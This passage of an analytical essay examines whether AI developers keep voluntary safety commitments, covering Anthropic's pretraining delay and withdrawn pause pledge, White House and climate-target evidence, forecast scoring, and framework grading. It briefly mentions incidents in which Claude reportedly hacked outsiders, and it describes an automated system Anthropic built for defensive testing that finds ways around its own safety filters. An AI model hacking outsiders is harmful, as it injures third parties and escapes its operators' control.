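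People also disagree about how much the November delay achieved. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, modelled how long the delay postpones dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the forecasters think this is slightly too low.

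Both assessments can be right. Anthropic may lose up to six weeks in the race to release its next model, but its researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime and start pretraining with better ones. The forecasters estimate that the world gains only about 5–7% of the 42 days. A grader who counted the whole delay as a reduction in risk would therefore give Anthropic far too much credit. However, the company may also use the time to improve its safeguards, which the estimate doesn't measure.

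Amodei also announced an experiment that may matter more, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Lifland estimates that if this continued throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. This shorter wait would have more effect than a longer single delay because it applies to one model after another. But that benefit depends on Anthropic continuing the experiment, perhaps while competitors don't wait, so a firm promise could make much more difference to the repeated wait than to a single delay that has already begun.

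### Other explanations for the delays

Commitments may have had little to do with most of these delays, because Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down in the same few months under very different policies. Anthropic had given up its commitment to pause, while OpenAI's policy still required safeguards during development at its Critical level. A shared cause, such as faster progress and the summer's security incidents, would explain both slowdowns. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the reason for slowing down was a change in his own views, caused partly by how fast AI had been advancing since about the summer.

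Politics may also have played a part. OpenAI's September decision became public a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and Beaumont says technology companies faced new pressure at the time over misuse of their models. A company also loses less by slowing down if its main competitor does the same. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reports that OpenAI said it had taken a step with its own next flagship model similar to Anthropic's November delay.

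Some outsiders doubt that the pauses were about safety. 刘 reports suspicions that "safety" could become a convenient explanation for a training run that had gone badly, since people outside OpenAI can't easily tell the difference. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and was moving its computers to the next stage of work. Another replied that faking a pause after such a public statement would be so egregious that someone inside would expose it.

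A company's finances don't settle whether it chose a delay or was forced into it. 刘 reports that OpenAI's operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion in the second quarter and that some investors were disappointed with its revenue. A company in that position has more to lose from choosing to delay, but also more reason to give a flattering explanation for a delay it didn't want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders may not see.

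The delays show that a developer can hold back a model without a specific promise to do so, but its earlier promises may still have mattered by shaping the company that made the decision. Karnofsky now expects policies to work mostly through committed employees, with other companies feeling pressure to match their visible results. If the old RSP helped Anthropic recruit such people, it may have contributed to the November delay, nine months after the company dropped its pause commitment. But Anthropic might have attracted the same people without the old RSP, and a grader can't tell from a handful of delays whether it did.

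## What is lost when a commitment is withdrawn

A commitment can be useful while it stands, but a grader also has to count the harm done when the developer drops it. The best evidence of that harm is the reaction to Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, because many people who had believed in the pause commitment wrote about it afterwards. Most of them belong to a small community of AI safety researchers and commentators, and nobody seems to have surveyed a wider group.

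### People who relied on it

In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka recalls complaining to Anthropic employees about what he saw as the company's broken informal promise not to push AI capabilities forward. They answered that the RSP bound the company. Employees also told Ruben Bloom in 2022 that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier, and later that the RSP was the reason not to worry. He now thinks both assurances have failed.

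The policy also helped Anthropic's staff answer critics. When someone complained online that the RSP didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger replied that the critic evidently hadn't read it, and objected to "exceedingly lazy takes". Hubinger now says he was describing what the text said, not predicting that it would never change. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thinks critics have taken that exchange out of context but expects that staff did sometimes use the policy to dismiss people. Mowshowitz, who collected many of these reactions in an April essay, adds that many people had accepted the RSP as a compromise, tolerating Anthropic's progress now because it would stop later if it couldn't meet the policy's conditions.

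The evidence about jobs is weaker. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, asked whether Anthropic had used the commitments to recruit people worried about safety. Thomas granted they had played some part, though he thought the talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more. Ó hÉigeartaigh also suspected that the commitments had helped attract investors, but he couldn't confirm it and Thomas wouldn't comment on fundraising.

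Karnofsky replied that such claims probably had some truth to them, but he was surprised to see so few specifics about who had promised what and who had made important plans because of it. He couldn't recall a case himself. He has a point, since Habryka and Bloom describe what employees told them, and neither says he took a job because of it. But the people most likely to have taken a job because of a promise work at Anthropic and often own part of it, so they have reasons not to complain in public. Thomas's concession is probably the best evidence available, because it went against his employer's interest.

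Habryka thinks the AI safety field lost the most. He estimates that roughly 60% of its talent and funding went into a plan in which organisations such as METR would test for dangerous abilities and companies or governments would commit to act on the results. He now considers that plan dead and wishes people had campaigned for direct regulation instead. Karnofsky disputes this history, saying that testing for dangerous abilities began before anyone proposed conditional commitments and has always attracted more resources than they did. A METR employee added that only two or three of its staff had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining, though another commenter listed more than a dozen with some background in the field.

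Even if Habryka's figure is right, much of that effort kept its value. The public still learns from METR's tests, and by the autumn METR was checking Anthropic's claims about its thresholds. The loss is the difference between what people achieved and what they would have achieved otherwise, which depends on whether a campaign for direct regulation would have succeeded.

All these people suffered their losses while the commitment was in force. Someone who turned down other work in 2024 because Anthropic had promised to pause had already lost that opportunity by February 2026, and would have lost more if Anthropic had waited until 2027 to say it was withdrawing the promise.

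### Belief in Anthropic's other commitments

Anthropic's staff kept using the word "commitment" after the rewrite, and people objected almost at once. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it was "committed to doing as well or better" than its competitors if they were all transparently doing the right thing. Thomas called the new policy's rules on reporting risks commitments. Habryka and Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic could now say only that it intended to do these things. One reader of the essay wrote that he no longer took anything the company said at face value.

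Mowshowitz distrusts only some of what Anthropic does. He gave it credit for standing up to the US Department of War, and he has more hope for a stand a company takes today than for one it says it will take later. Nearly all commitments in a safety framework are about what a company will do later.

Williams and Freund reacted more favorably to the rewrite, largely because of the new Roadmap and Risk Reports. Those documents give outsiders more to check, so they don't have to trust Anthropic as much, though Anthropic still writes most of the content.

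The rewrite was still counting against Anthropic eight months later. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft of a federal AI bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. In *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, Gold (2026) described the company as being on the defensive.

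Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had earlier challenged OpenAI's reading of its own framework, then listed nine things that made him doubt what kind of company Anthropic was (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). They included the 2026 rewrite and the separate compliance framework, which has no binding rules on models that Anthropic uses internally. Calvin also listed the draft bill, $500 billion in deals for computing power, and a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders.

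Dario Amodei answered on 21 October with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that the decisions included holding back the Mythos models from February, when the company first had them, until June. Amodei thought the delay had probably used up much of a several-month lead. He also cited the company's support for SB 53, its strict biological safeguards and its refusal to sell to companies controlled from China.

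Amodei regarded four of Calvin's items, including the computing deals, as ordinary business. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled three others better, among them the letter and the draft bill. But he defended the rewrite and the compliance framework, arguing that the company needed the flexibility.

Amodei's list gave evidence that Anthropic makes sacrifices, but Calvin was asking whether anyone could rely on it to make the next one. Of the nine decisions Amodei listed, the biological safeguards are the clearest case of Anthropic doing something expensive that it had promised years earlier. They answer Calvin better than the delay to Mythos, which no commitment required. The exchange can't show how much trust the rewrite itself destroyed, because the rewrite was one of nine complaints and the argument had started over the draft bill.

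### Belief in every developer's commitments

Some people drew conclusions about the whole industry. Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could recall, every AI company that had promised to take an expensive safety measure in the future had backed out "as soon as the bill comes due". The journalist Garrison Lovely called self-regulation a farce. Mowshowitz asked why any other company should make such a promise if the one best known for caring about safety wouldn't keep it.

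Yudkowsky asked for credit for calling the RSP empty, but a commenter on Mowshowitz's essay looked for a place where he had said so in advance and found none. That doesn't affect his argument about the industry. OpenAI's treatment of its computing pledge supports that argument, as do the pause commitments that other developers weakened.

When a developer withdraws a commitment, the loss of trust is harmful only if the earlier trust was justified. If outsiders thought a developer had an 80% chance of pausing and the true figure was 20%, the withdrawal corrected a mistake, and people who now press for laws instead are better off. Withdrawal does damage when it leads people to stop believing a promise that the developer would have kept. For example, two companies might each be willing to pause if it trusted the other to do the same. After enough broken promises, neither trusts the other, so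 both continue development even though both were sincere.

The reaction may also discourage companies from making demanding promises, because they could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to. The reader who no longer took Anthropic at its word was distressed that people were punishing it for breaking safety promises more than they punished OpenAI, which he thought had laughed at the idea of safety.

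### The message to lawmakers

Karnofsky thought lawmakers might conclude from the rewrite that companies' safety standards were empty talk, or that companies couldn't keep the risks low without regulation. He considers both conclusions mostly true, and counts it in the rewrite's favour that it conveyed them. The news site Semafor reported the dropped pledge alongside recent remarks by the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggesting that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

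A true message helps only if lawmakers hear it. One commenter complained that Karnofsky had buried the sentence "We can't leave this up to the companies" two-thirds of the way through a long essay. Another wanted Amodei to say publicly that a pause was possible and desirable, instead of treating the lack of political will as something Anthropic couldn't influence.

Karnofsky claimed that laws are easier to pass when they require what companies already do. Mowshowitz took the claim to be about what companies have committed to do, and objected that this would be a reason to keep the commitments. But no company had ever paused because of its framework, so lawmakers lost a written promise they could have copied when the pause commitment was dropped, but they did not lose an existing practice.

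Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the damage was done before the withdrawal, when people used the voluntary commitments to argue for a gradual approach while governments were more willing to consider strict rules. Thomas replied that the aim had been to get the commitments into law, and that trying them voluntarily had shown, before any thresholds became law, how hard it was to set precise ones years ahead. In its announcement of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic credits the RSP with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt frameworks, and with informing the laws that now require them, which remained in force after the rewrite. In October, Hashim still thought there was ample opportunity to regulate AI, so the withdrawal had evidently not ended it.

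### Experiments on broken promises

Amodei's reply assumes that voluntary good deeds can make up for a promise the company dropped. Research on personal promises suggests that they do so poorly. In *Worth Keeping but Not Exceeding* (2014), Ayelet Gneezy and Nicholas Epley studied imagined promises, remembered promises and promises made to people in a laboratory.

In the laboratory, participants had a set of puzzles to solve for money, and a partner promised to solve ten of them. The partner then solved five, ten or fifteen. Participants thought much less of a partner who solved five than of one who solved ten. But they thought hardly any better of a partner who solved fifteen, although the extra five puzzles were worth as much to them as the missing five. A final experiment suggested that this was because people gave special credit for keeping a promise, not because they ignored the additional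 effort.

If the same is true of developers, a company gains the most goodwill by promising what it can do and then doing exactly that, as Birch does. Anthropic might also have gained more from holding back Mythos if it had promised to beforehand.

The effect is probably in the same direction for AI developers, but not the same size. In the laboratory, a partner makes one clear promise to one person, who sees the outcome within the hour. Anthropic made a conditional promise to the public, most of whom had never heard of it, and its lawyers, staff and critics still disagree about what it meant. Customers who only want a good model may not care at all, while someone who chose a career because of the promise may care far more than a participant who lost the payment for five puzzles. A company can also replace its leaders or explain itself at length. The experiments measured what people thought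 of the promiser rather than the harm, and a developer that far exceeds a modest promise may make the world safer even if it earns no thanks.

### Does it help to withdraw openly and early?

Even Anthropic's critics mostly preferred an open revision to the alternatives. Mowshowitz thanked the company for announcing the change in advance, and thought that changing a policy quietly just before a release was especially bad. Habryka called the old RSP unworkable and agreed that Anthropic should abandon it, but he wanted people to hold the company accountable for making the promise. People who had relied on the pause commitment had almost nine months to change their plans before Anthropic declared that the threshold for AI-driven acceleration had been met.

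Karnofsky worried that a last-minute switch would set a bad example, which is another reason not to wait. He also thought the last possible moment might come fairly soon.

A company that withdraws a commitment early gives up a promise it might never have had to break, since better safeguards or new laws could have arrived first. A company that revises a commitment openly also gives other companies arguments they can reuse. A developer that breaks its word in secret at least implies that it should have kept it, whereas Anthropic publicly explained why a responsible company shouldn't pause alone. Mowshowitz expects this to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

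Being open about a change can also hurt a company. Anthropic got months of criticism for a change it announced, while OpenAI's computing pledge attracted little attention until the team it was meant for had broken up. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a looser commitment is worse. Mowshowitz answers that public anger was the only thing enforcing the commitments. Both concerns are reasonable, and a grader can address them by penalising every withdrawal but penalising concealed ones much more.

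By that standard Anthropic did fairly well, with one reservation. Thomas says staff were discussing something like the new policy as early as January 2025, and that drafts close to the final version had been widely visible inside the company for at least three months. Outsiders kept relying on the old text during that time. Thomas doesn't think the company changed its position at a single point, and Mowshowitz says he has confirmation that the board approved the changes only "very recently". Even so, the company could have told the public that the pause commitment was under review.

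### Who pays

For a commitment like Anthropic's pause, the net value of not keeping it (R in the expected-value model) was probably somewhat below zero. The promise seems to have prompted little work on the hardest safeguards, and it led some people to plan around a pause that was never likely. Anthropic limited the damage by withdrawing the promise openly and keeping the standard as a recommendation. If R is −1 on the scale used earlier, the ambitious commitment with a 0.3 chance of being kept is worth 2.3 instead of 3.0. R could well be positive for a commitment that makes a developer start building at once, because the work can outlast the promise.

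Most of the loss falls on people other than the developer. Anthropic kept the staff it had recruited and the benefit of the criticism it had avoided, while those who had trusted it lost time and influence, and more sincere developers may now struggle to be believed. This makes companies too willing to withdraw. In the earlier example, a developer would keep its promise as long as the safeguard cost less than $800 million, counting the $300 million it would lose by backing out. If backing out also cost outsiders the equivalent of $400 million, the promise would be worth keeping as long as the safeguard cost less than $1.2 billion, even before counting any reduction in risk. Between those two figures, the developer saves money by withdrawing, but outsiders lose more than the developer saves.

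## Signs in advance that a commitment will or will not be kept

Outsiders bear most of the loss when a developer drops a commitment, so they have good reason to estimate beforehand how likely that is. The few cases at AI developers can't support much of an estimate on their own, but there are larger samples of voluntary promises, including those that AI companies made to the White House and the climate targets of companies and countries.

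### What sixteen companies did about their White House promises

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 had done by the end of 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and searched each company's own publications for evidence that it had met each one. Two researchers separately scored each company on every item. They agreed in about three-quarters of the 480 cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

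The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, did much better than the other companies. But all six members were among the first seven signers, so it is hard to tell how much signing early or being a member contributes to the higher scores.

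Companies did worst on protecting their model weights. The average score was 17% according to the paper's abstract and 23% according to its results, and the difference depends on whether Palantir gets no marks or full marks. Either way, at least ten companies scored zero. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws had the next lowest score, 34%. The highest score, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them. But half of the companies made no such models and got the points automatically, so a commitment can improve a company's record without ever applying to it.

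Cost explains some of this pattern. Protecting weights is expensive and customers hardly notice it, while describing what a model can do is also good advertising, and all 16 companies did it. But half of them showed no evidence of a reward programme for reporting flaws that covered AI, even though such a programme is cheap for companies of this size.

The study measured public evidence of conduct, which may differ from the conduct itself. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company might protect its model weights well without disclosing how. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other practices worked against it, and they could not tell what the companies would have done without the commitments. A grader therefore shouldn't read 53% as the chance that an AI company will keep a commitment.

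### Are ambitious promises less likely to be kept?

Corporate climate targets are a bigger sample, and most have a known outcome. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) covers 1,041 companies with targets for cutting emissions by 2020. Of these, 633 reported meeting their target and 88 reported missing it. The other 320, or 31%, stopped reporting on the target without disclosing the outcome.

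In 2017, for example, Finnair said that by 2020 it would cut the intensity of its emissions by about 17% from 2013 levels. When 2020 came, Finnair didn't mention the target in its financial statements, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability*. It had set new targets for 2025 and 2045.

Some companies that stopped reporting on their targets had replaced them with harder ones. But Jiang and colleagues used published emissions to work out the results for some of the companies that stopped reporting, and 63% of those would have missed their targets. If that share held for all 320 that stopped reporting, about 290 companies missed their targets, including those that reported a failure. That is more than three times the number that reported one.

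Companies with more ambitious targets were no more likely to report a failure. Ioannou, Li and Serafeim (2016) had earlier found, in data from the same source, that companies with harder carbon targets completed a larger percentage of them. These results count against a simple trade-off between ambition and reliability. But hard targets may still disappear more often, and companies in the most polluting industries, where cuts are difficult, did abandon more of theirs.

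The evidence on countries is also mixed. Brookings' *Success of the Paris Agreement* describes a survey in which researchers asked 829 climate negotiators and scientists how ambitious countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement were, and how confident they were that the countries would honour them. Experts who thought their own country's pledge was ambitious for its economic strength also tended to expect the country to keep it. But when the researchers measured ambition against what each country would have to do for the world to limit warming to 1.5°C, the more ambitious pledges were less credible.

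Alder's promise is ambitious in the second sense, because Alder based it on the danger rather than on its own abilities. The survey therefore supports the trade-off for the kind of commitment that people argue about most. The survey's more encouraging result applies to a developer that sets itself demanding goals within its abilities, as Karnofsky recommends. However, the survey measured expectations, and people who admire their government may rate it highly on both questions.

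Actual results were worse for an earlier set of pledges, which countries made in 2009 for 2020. *Revisiting Copenhagen climate mitigation targets* found that 12 of 34 countries missed their targets. Another seven met their targets for domestic emissions, but trade moved some of their emissions abroad.

A study can also miss the trade-off between ambition and reliability if more careful developers make harder promises. Suppose a careful developer keeps 90% of its easy promises and 50% of its hard ones, while a careless developer keeps 50% and 10%. If the careful one makes only hard promises and the careless one only easy ones, both keep half, and ambition seems to make no difference. Yet each is 40 percentage points less likely to keep a hard promise than an easy one. So a grader shouldn't assume that a developer with ambitious promises is unreliable, but should still expect p, the probability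 that a promise is kept, to fall when the same developer makes harder promises.

### Cost, timing and whether the safeguard exists

The most useful thing to estimate is probably how much the developer will have to give up when the commitment comes into force. It might have to hire some staff, lose some customers or stop developing its main product. The more it has to give up, the stronger the temptation to withdraw. Among companies with 2020 climate targets, those in the energy sector had the highest share of targets that disappeared, at about 39%. The AI developers' pause commitments, which required the largest sacrifices in their frameworks, also did badly. A small sacrifice is weaker evidence that a commitment will be kept than a large one is that it won't be, since xAI was late with a document it had already drafted.

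The grader also needs a rough forecast of when the condition will be met, to compare with how long the safeguard takes to build. If the safeguard takes four years and the condition will be met in two, the developer will have to stop, withdraw the commitment or breach it. A distant condition is also risky, because it gives the company time to replace its leaders or change its mind.

Early progress is a good sign if anyone can measure it. Jiang and colleagues compared each company's progress with a steady pace towards its target, at which a company halfway through the period would have made half of the promised cut. Companies that later missed or abandoned their targets were more likely to have fallen behind that pace in earlier years. Safety frameworks rarely include milestones of this kind, and a grader could reasonably mark a framework down for lacking them.

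A commitment to a safeguard that already works somewhere is much more likely to be kept than one that depends on a discovery, because a company can assign people to build a known safeguard but can't schedule a discovery. It also matters whether the developer has said what the safeguard is, which Anthropic never fully did for ASL-4. Wang and colleagues found that vague wording was a main reason their two scorers disagreed.

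Vague wording also makes it easier for a developer to claim success. Salesforce said it had met the White House commitment on reporting flaws because it had a reward programme, but it didn't say that the programme covered its AI systems. Developers may therefore be less likely to introduce a safeguard when the promise is vague, yet more likely to report that they kept the promise.

### Exits, resources and outside pressure

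Escape clauses and the power to amend make it less likely that the safeguard will be in place. The economists Kydland and Prescott, quoted by the research service GSDRC, defined commitment devices as arrangements that make changing the rules "difficult and time-consuming". By that definition, the RSP protected the pause commitment somewhat, since removing that commitment took Karnofsky a year. It protected the rule about insiders much less, since Anthropic narrowed that rule in a footnote days before a release. A grader can check who has to approve a change, whether outsiders get notice first, and how often the developer has loosened its rules.

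Money and staff are evidence that a commitment will be kept because the developer has to provide them before the commitment falls due. In the climate survey, the quality of a country's government institutions explained more of the differences in credibility than any other factor, while the economic costs and benefits of cutting emissions explained little. The nearest equivalent inside a company is probably a named owner who controls a budget. OpenAI's Superalignment team had well-known leaders and a public promise of computing power, but it had to ask other people for the chips.

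Executive bonuses are a weaker sign that a commitment will be kept than they seem. In *Difficulty of Sustainability Performance Targets in CEO Bonus Plans*, Lenihan and Brennan (2023) found that large American companies set the sustainability targets in these plans below what they had already achieved. Ioannou and colleagues found that difficult carbon targets raised completion less where companies offered money for meeting them. If a developer ties executives' pay to a safety goal, a grader should check who chose the goal.

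Outside attention seems to help companies keep their commitments. Companies whose emissions got more media coverage met more of their 2020 targets and abandoned fewer. But in countries that required environmental disclosure, companies met fewer targets, because more of the targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that under pressure, dropping a target may do a company less harm than missing it, though companies in countries without the requirement may also have been too quick to report success. The first explanation, if correct, is a concern for California's law, which penalizes developers for breaking a commitment but not for rewriting it.

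A penalty also requires someone to notice the failure. Journalists covered only three of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and all three had admitted it themselves. Shares in two of them, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, did 4–6% worse than expected around the time of the coverage. Across the whole group, Jiang and colleagues found no significant penalty from investors, the media or ratings agencies, although companies had gained better environmental ratings when they announced the targets. So before counting outside pressure as a good sign, a grader should find out who will check the commitment when it falls due and whether they will have enough information to tell if it was kept.

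### Past record and Anthropic's Roadmap

A past record is most informative when the earlier commitments have come due and were about as demanding as the new one. The reason for a failure matters too. The climate survey warns that outsiders can mistake an honest attempt that didn't work for a refusal to comply. A developer that spent heavily on a safeguard and couldn't make it work has missed its commitment, but it is more likely to keep the next one than a developer that never started.

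Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap could eventually be a much better record, because each goal has a date and several came with a level of confidence. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) gives the original wording of goals no longer on the list and what happened to them.

| Goal | Original date | Stated confidence | Result by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Two under way by 2 April |
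| Finish an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | High | Finished on 29 March |
| List what extreme security would need, with costs and timing | 15 May 2026 | None | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | None | Met, in Anthropic's view |
| Build a prototype that ties a model's output to a specific set of weights | 30 September 2026 | None | Met |
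| Check that Claude's training and behaviour fit its published principles | 1 October 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Partly done, then retired |
| Outdo the bug bounty at finding ways around safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Met on 6 October |

Anthropic met five of the seven goals on time or within about a week. It counted its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), dated June, as meeting the policy goal, but didn't announce this until 8 July.

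The developer postponed the deadline for the security list ten days before the date because it wanted staff to work on a broader set of security improvements. When it declared the goal broadly achieved, it said it had built test environments but had not focused on physical security, which the original plan included. The goal slipped when the same staff were needed for other work, which is a small example of why staffing is worth watching.

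The retired goal concerned Claude's Constitution, the public document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. In July Anthropic had already loosened the goal by counting the 90 days it had to publish changes to the Constitution from when it used a model trained on the new version, instead of from when it made the changes internally. In October it reported that it had kept the document up to date and tested its models against it. But it had tested its own arguments about alignment less thoroughly than intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data because the checks found nothing that other reviews had missed. That may well be a sensible use of staff time, but Anthropic had not done everything it set out to do, and it retired the goal 18 days after the goal's deadline.

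The early success against the bug bounty is more impressive. Anthropic built an automated system to find ways around its filters and tested it on three generations of them, using the same eight questions that outside participants had received. The system matched the best human answer once and beat it in the other 23 cases, taking one or two days instead of weeks or months. But Anthropic judged the result itself, and the comparison covered only filters for biological weapons, while the goal also mentioned chemical weapons.

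Unlike the companies whose climate targets vanished, Anthropic kept the old text public, so anyone can compare it with the result. But none of these goals required it to give up a release or slow its research much. We can therefore learn something from the results about how well it plans, but almost nothing about whether it would keep a promise to pause.

### Scoring the forecasts

A stated confidence that a developer will meet a goal is a forecast, and the Brier score measures how good a set of forecasts was. The score is the average of (f − o)² over all the goals, where f is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the developer met the goal and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

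Anthropic gave its confidence in words, so a grader has to choose the numbers. Suppose "highly confident" means 0.9, "moderate confidence" means 0.7, and the overall forecast for the Constitution goal was moderate. The goal counts as missed because Anthropic didn't complete all of it.

| Goal | f | o | (f − o)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data retention report | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Outdoing the bug bounty | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
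| Claude's Constitution | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |

The average is 0.59 ÷ 3, or about 0.20, slightly better than guessing. A forecaster who had said 0.9 for all three would have scored 0.28, worse than guessing, because confident mistakes add heavily to the score. On average, forecasters score best when they give the probability they actually believe. If the true chance is 0.7, saying 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, and saying 0.9 gives 0.25.

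The score depends less on the number assigned to "moderate" than on what counts as meeting a goal. If "moderate" means 0.6 or 0.8, the score becomes 0.18 or 0.23, but if a more generous grader counts the Constitution goal as met, it falls to 0.06. A grader should write down what would count before the deadline and score each goal against its original wording and date. Otherwise a developer could improve its score by moving a deadline it was about to miss.

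A developer can get a good score without setting ambitious goals. If it listed only work it had nearly finished, and gave each item a 95% chance, it would score almost zero. The score helps a grader decide how far to believe the developer the next time it says it is confident. Graders can also use it to check their own estimates of p.

### Two commitments as they looked in January 2025

In January 2025, neither Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards against misuse nor its protection against theft by a state had yet fallen due. Here is how the signs might have looked to an outsider at the time:

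| Sign | ASL-3 safeguards against misuse | Protection against theft by a state |
|---|---|---|
| Cost when due | Staff, computing power and some blocked customers | Possibly years of much slower development |
| Timing | Perhaps the next generation of models | Later, but perhaps sooner than anyone could build it |
| Existence and definition | Described since 2023, and partly a matter of improving known methods | No company had it, and Anthropic was still defining ASL-4 |
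| Exits | Escape clause and power to amend | The same, with far more reason to use them |
| Work under way | Public evidence of attack testing and rewards for reporting flaws | Public evidence of some security work, but not of limiting access to the weights to staff who needed it |
| Outside checks | Anyone could try to get around the filters | Hardly any, since outsiders can't test the security and a theft might stay secret |
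| Past record | Some late or incomplete tests | Nothing comparable had fallen due |

The entries about work under way come from evidence that Wang and colleagues gathered up to the end of 2024. An outsider could have judged timing from *The Checklist*, a plan that an Anthropic research lead published in September 2024. It placed the company's best models at ASL-2 and assumed that the first AI able to transform society would bring ASL-4 risks.

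An outsider might reasonably have given the commitment on misuse safeguards a probability of about 0.8 of being kept, and the commitment on protection against states about 0.1. Anthropic activated the misuse safeguards in May 2025 and turned the protection against states into a recommendation in February 2026. Those forecasts would earn a Brier score of 0.025, which is very good, but the score is worthless as evidence because anyone choosing the probabilities now already knows the outcomes.

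### Hindsight and small numbers

It is easy to remember only the signs that turned out to be right. According to Habryka, some Anthropic employees thought the company was on track for security against states. An outsider who believed them in January 2025 could have put p well above 0.5.

These two commitments also can't show which sign matters most, since almost all the signs favoured the same commitment. Protection against states was expensive, undefined, unavailable and hard to check, and any one of these problems might have been enough to make that commitment fail. Cases where the signs disagree are more informative. OpenAI probably broke its promise of computing power, although the promise was fairly specific and needed no new science. The expense and the lack of any outside check mattered more. Anthropic finished early on its commitment to outdo the bug bounty, even though this took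 uncertain research.

With so few cases, a useless sign can easily look like a good one. Suppose a grader tests six signs on five past commitments, and each sign is no better than a coin toss. Each has a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five outcomes, so the chance that at least one of the six does is about 17%. A short record can mislead in the same way, since a developer that keeps only half of its promises still has a 1 in 8 chance of keeping three in a row.

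Graders can guard against hindsight bias by publishing their forecasts before the due dates, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) includes several dates they could use. A proposal on how governments can support outside evaluators is due on 15 December 2026. The central record of AI development and a system that investigates attacks with little or no human help are both due on 1 January 2027. A large set of security improvements is due in July 2027, although Anthropic aims to complete only "a strong majority" of them.

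Anthropic's goal for 15 January is a policy for governments on the pace of AI development, and it can meet that goal by publishing either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one. A forecaster could reasonably put the chance of Anthropic meeting the goal at 97% without knowing whether it will publish a proposal.

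## Building a grade that weighs stringency against realism

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute have both graded safety frameworks more than once, and neither has a fixed way to mark a developer down for being unlikely to keep its commitments.

### What current graders measure

Stelling and colleagues, who did SaferAI's latest assessment, score only the text of a company's safety framework. They score each company from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria, giving more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider", and take a weighted average. SaferAI's first assessment also counted published research and the safety reports released with new models. The team stopped counting these partly because a paper may describe an experiment the company has since dropped, and partly because large companies publish more.

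This makes companies easier to compare, but a company can earn full marks for a promise it ignores. xAI said in its framework that it would share its test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. Stelling and colleagues mention this case themselves.

They do lower a score when the text gets weaker. xAI lost marks when it replaced a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards with a statement that it "may" show outside testers some unredacted documents. Google DeepMind lost marks when it stopped naming the internal bodies that review its decisions. So a developer loses marks for openly weakening a promise but not for breaking it while leaving the text unchanged, which is backwards.

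Anthropic's score of 34% is for version 2.2 of its RSP, from May 2025. The February 2026 rewrite came after the assessment had closed, so it didn't affect the score.

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on what they do as well as what they write. Its seven reviewers used 37 indicators across six domains. The Safety Frameworks domain, which borrows its structure from SaferAI, covers what companies have written. Others cover conduct, such as Risk Assessment, which counts only tests that a company has carried out, not tests it has promised.

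On whistleblowing, the institute has one indicator for the quality of a company's policy and another for its record. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. By contrast, none of the four indicators for safety frameworks measures whether the company did what its framework said. Reviewers may take broken commitments into account, since the institute sets no weights within a domain. But it keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many of them penalised Anthropic for dropping its pause commitment, or by how much.

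Anthropic's overall grade hardly changed after the rewrite. The Future of Life Institute had also graded the company in December 2025, which allows a comparison:

| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B | C+ |
| Current harms | C+ | B- |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | B- |
| Existential safety | D | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | B- | B |
| Information sharing | A- | B+ |
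| Overall | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |

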